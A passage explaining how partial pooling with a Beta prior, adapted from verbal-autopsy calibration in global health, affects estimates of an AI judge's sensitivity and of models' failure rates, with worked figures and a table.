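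Global health researchers use partial pooling for a similar problem. An algorithm assigns a cause of death from an interview about the person who died, and its error rates differ between countries. *VA-Calibration* (2026) gives each country's sensitivity the prior Beta(0.5 + 2ωφ, 0.5 + 2ω(1 − φ)), where φ is the common sensitivity and ω sets how strongly each country's estimate is pulled toward φ. A very large ω makes the sensitivities nearly the same in all countries, and an ω of zero shares no information between them. The model estimates ω from the data.

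If an AI judge flags x of m failures, its estimated sensitivity would be (x + 0.5 + 2ωφ)/(m + 1 + 2ω). With φ = 0.75 and ω = 5, B's 6 out of 10 gives 67% instead of 60%. With 60 out of 100, the estimate is 61%, so the adjustment shrinks as labels accumulate.

Two models provide almost no information about how widely judge error rates vary, so the assumptions about ω determine how far the estimates move. *Modeling Structure and Country-specific Heterogeneity in Misclassification Matrices* (2023) uses assumptions that favour the simpler common model when data are scarce. When failures are rare, this is a gradual version of test-then-share, because it treats models with few labels as alike until there is evidence that they differ.

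Partial pooling also does the most harm to a model that really is different. Suppose B is one of ten models and the judge catches 90% of the other nine models' failures, which makes the common sensitivity 87%. If experts find ten failures from B and the judge flagged six, B's estimated failure rate depends on ω:

| Strength of the pull | Estimated sensitivity on B | Estimated failure rate of B |
|---|---|---|
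| None (ω = 0) | 59% | 2.0% |
| Moderate (ω = 5) | 72% | 1.6% |
| Complete (ω infinite) | 87% | 1.4% |

A's estimated failure rate stays close to 2% throughout. B therefore looks about a third safer than A under full sharing but no safer without it, and ten failures are too few to tell which estimate is right.
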